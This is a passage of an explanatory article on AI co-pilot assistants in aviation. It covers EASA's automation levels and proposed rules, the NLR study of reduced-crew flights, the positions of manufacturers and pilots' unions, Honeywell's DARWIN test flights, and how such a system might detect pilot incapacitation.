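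| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Flies the go-around while the pilot watches and can stop it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flies the go-around with nobody supervising |

Prompts and advice are both Level 1 because the pilot still decides what to do. An action is Level 2 or 3, depending on whether someone oversees it. If an assistant lands an aircraft whose only pilot is unconscious, the landing fits Level 3 better than Level 2, even if the pilot supervised the same assistant earlier in the flight.

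A system at a low level can still pose a high risk. The wrong flap advice in the MIT simulator study would be Level 1, and both pilots who followed it crashed. EASA also wants the amount of evidence required for a system to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. By that standard, advice that a busy pilot will follow without checking needs almost as much evidence as an action the system takes itself.

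### Current and proposed rules

So far, EASA has set out its expectations for AI mainly in concept papers, which are guidance, not binding rules. The second paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Its human factors chapter addresses explanations, teamwork between people and AI, the style of interaction, and how to manage human errors and system failures.

One of the paper's examples is a system that taxis an aircraft by itself. The crew monitors it and can override or disconnect it at any time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. That is a good safeguard on the ground, where the crew can usually stop the aircraft, but a pilot who disconnects an assistant on approach has to start flying immediately.

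On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover human factors, ethics and evidence that a system works as intended, again for Levels 1 and 2. EASA's 2026 conference paper says the human role should be clear and workable, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. The paper doesn't give a maximum workload or a minimum time for a veto, so it doesn't establish whether ten seconds would be enough.

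Public comments on EASA's proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency had not responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA also plans to issue guidance on acceptable ways to comply.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. The November proposal stops at Level 2, so the draft is an early step towards rules for an assistant that acts without supervision.

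An AI co-pilot's prompts would also have to fit the existing rules for cockpit alerts. The US certification rule for large aircraft, section 25.1322, requires alerts that crews can easily notice and understand, even when several come at once. Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, such as hearing and sight. Designers must minimise false and nuisance alerts, and each alert must disappear once its cause ends. Europe has a very similar rule.

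Showing that an adaptive assistant meets these requirements is harder than showing that a fixed alert does. If the assistant prompts one pilot but not another, testers have to check its estimates of the pilots as well as its readings of the aircraft.

The FAA has also warned about the problem that Wiener called "clumsy automation". Its *Safety Framework Aircraft Automation* says automation may reduce workload in normal operations but increase it in demanding ones, including when the pilot has to manage failures. Testing an assistant only on routine flights could therefore give a misleadingly good result.

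The FAA tightened its crew requirements on 29 September 2026 by ending exemptions that had let one pilot fly several Cessna Citation models certified for two, according to Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*. These are conventional business jets, so the FAA was not ruling on AI assistants.

### The European study of reduced crews

Supervising an AI co-pilot is hardest on flights with fewer pilots, because there may be nobody else in the cockpit to catch a bad intervention or notice that the AI failed to intervene when it should have. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. Later, large airliners could fly with a single pilot for the whole flight.

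EASA commissioned a study, led by NLR, of flying with one pilot at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that it was not currently possible to show that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as keeping two in the cockpit.

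One reason was the loss of cross-checking. In the experiments, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin initially chose the wrong diversion airport. The mistake was corrected only after the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues think software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but certainly not every task and decision with current technology.

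The sleeping pilot is also a weak backup. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. The experiments found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an engine fire, but there were few participants, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet would be much harder to handle, because the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

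Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable but were bored. In 80% of crews, pilots reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Workload could still become high during a complex failure. When a passenger became ill, pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. An assistant might therefore help by prompting the pilot to call for help early, since the pilot may not realise how busy the next few minutes will be.

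Toilet breaks are also a problem. The planned periods alone last up to 150 minutes, and the pilot has to stay strapped in throughout, but healthy pilots take a toilet break a little more than every two hours on average.

The study doesn't prove that these flights would be unsafe. The manufacturers did not give details of several planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well they would work. But a regulator can't rely on those systems until it has seen evidence that they work.

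EASA now plans to focus on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, and to consider smaller crews only if that technology proves its safety benefit there. This order is sensible because the second pilot can catch the AI assistant's mistakes while airlines collect data. However, good results with two pilots would not show how often the second pilot had prevented a problem unless someone also recorded those corrections.

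### Manufacturers and pilots' unions

According to Rutten and colleagues, manufacturers argue that existing automation, combined with advanced systems, new procedures and training, is good enough for one pilot to handle long periods of cruise. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* describes a similar technical case, that more resilient aircraft systems and better support for pilots have improved overall performance.

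Companies developing the assistants also point to growing air traffic and a possible shortage of pilots. Their stated aim is to make flights at least as safe as with a full crew, with no more workload, according to SESAR JU, the EU's partnership for air traffic research. In AIN's *eVTOL Programs Prompt Agile Innovation* (2025), Jolana Dvorska, a research manager at Honeywell, said that assistants could sometimes "take over the decision while the pilot focuses on thinking".

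Pilots' unions want at least two pilots in the cockpit throughout the flight. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) welcomed the study, and its technical director, Juan-Carlos Lozano, said the push for smaller crews "is not about addressing a safety gap". ECA believes the push is commercial and that new technology should complement a crew of two, not replace it. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign page from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

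The savings are less certain than that slogan suggests. The ECA says in a position paper that the aim is to stretch the limits on pilots' flight time by giving them more rest on board. Rutten and colleagues assumed those limits would stay the same, so they did not expect an economic benefit. The financial case may therefore depend on longer duty periods, which would make fatigue even more important.

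Fatigue is already common among pilots. According to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026), 76% of 7,200 pilots surveyed for ECA reported a "microsleep", a brief involuntary sleep, on duty in the previous month. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower rate would be a serious problem on flights with one pilot. Fatigue also means that a second pilot is not always alert enough to catch mistakes, so a good drowsiness monitor could help today's crews too.

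The unions have the stronger case for now. The study supports their main safety claim, and the manufacturers did not give the researchers the details that might have rebutted it.

### DARWIN's test flights

DARWIN, a European project led by Honeywell, is developing an assistant for flights with one pilot at the controls. CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN* describes it as a Level 2 system. One part monitors the pilot for drowsiness, sleep and "obvious" incapacitation. Another predicts the pilot's task load along the route, much as the Munich system does. A third divides tasks between the pilot and the automation.

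At the end of 2024, the task load predictions still did not account well enough for multitasking or for switching between unrelated tasks, which is when a lone pilot is most likely to need help. The developers also needed to predict more accurately when each task would occur.

In May 2025, four test pilots made four flights in a Pipistrel Panthera, a light aircraft with four seats, near Gorizia in Italy. They acted out several emergencies, according to DLR:

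- When the pilot seemed drowsy, the assistant gave several levels of alert and took over some tasks.
- When the pilot seemed incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing procedure.
- When a passenger fell ill, it took on jobs such as suggesting a diversion or contacting air traffic control.

DLR's *DARWIN* says the flights confirmed that the system can reduce workload and improve situational awareness. Four flights are far too few to establish this, and DLR's account includes no workload measurements or comparison with flights without the assistant. The trials show that the system's parts can work together in a real aircraft.

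The pilots were also only pretending to be drowsy, so the flights could not show whether the alerts would wake an exhausted pilot. Taking tasks away from a drowsy pilot could even make them sleepier. It might be better to leave the pilot some simple, regular tasks and wake a colleague if there is one.

### Telling an incapacitated pilot from a silent one

During cruise, a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for many minutes, so inactivity is weak evidence that something is wrong. Honeywell's monitor therefore uses a camera to track blinking, eye closure, yawning and head posture, and processes this data every 30 seconds, according to AIN's *Honeywell and Harmon Eyes Tackle Pilot Sleepiness in the Flight Deck* (2025). Pilots are harder to monitor than drivers because they look in many directions and can move around or leave the controls.

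Honeywell tested its drowsiness alerts on tired employees, but a medical emergency is harder to simulate. A pilot having a stroke could sit upright with both eyes open. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every aspect of incapacitation, and *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) also describes suitable sensors as either missing or too unreliable.

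Rutten and colleagues expect pilots to reject invasive monitoring, in which they include measuring heart activity with electrocardiography and brain activity with EEG. If they are right, airlines could not use much of the equipment proposed for measuring pilots' mental state in flight, however accurate it became.

An AI co-pilot should monitor the pilot better than a human colleague would. In a 1971 study cited by Rutten and colleagues, fellow pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a simulated subtle incapacitation. A colleague can see that someone is sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask what is wrong.

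An assistant could also check on the pilot by asking for a response. Some trains have a vigilance device that the driver must respond to regularly, and Rutten and colleagues suggest that a cockpit might need something similar. If the pilot has 30 seconds to answer each check, the assistant would have to check every two minutes to detect a complete incapacitation in 90 seconds on average. A pilot who is alone for 150 minutes would be checked 75 times. Counting any button press or radio call as an answer would reduce the interruptions, but not by much during a quiet cruise.

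False alarms are a serious problem in detecting sudden, complete incapacitation because it is so rare. Rutten and colleagues put its probability at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, but don't say what period this covers. If they mean once per million flight hours, a detector with one false alarm every 10,000 flight hours would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Drowsiness is much more common, so a larger share of drowsiness alerts would be correct.

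The harm from a mistake depends on what the assistant does next. Asking the pilot "Are you all right?" when nothing is wrong takes a few seconds of their time. Waking a colleague for no reason interrupts that pilot's rest, and a needless automatic landing diverts the flight.

Locking the pilot out of the controls is the most dangerous response to get wrong. Rutten and colleagues say the design must prevent an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls. But such a system could also lock out a healthy pilot, who would then have no way to stop it. After MCAS, it is hard to justify giving a system that power based on evidence from a camera. With a second pilot on board, the assistant could keep the aircraft steady and let that pilot decide whether to lock out the other. On a flight with only one pilot, the assistant might have to decide by itself or ask someone on the ground.

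Failing to notice that the pilot is incapacitated usually matters less in cruise, where the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady for several minutes, than on approach. On the fast approach, the aircraft would reach the ground before the average colleague in the 1971 study noticed anything wrong. If the pilot doesn't answer on approach, an automatic go-around could give the assistant time to ask again. The go-around would be reasonably safe whether the pilot was unconscious or just busy, as long as a conscious pilot could cancel it at once, for instance because of smoke in the cabin or very little fuel.
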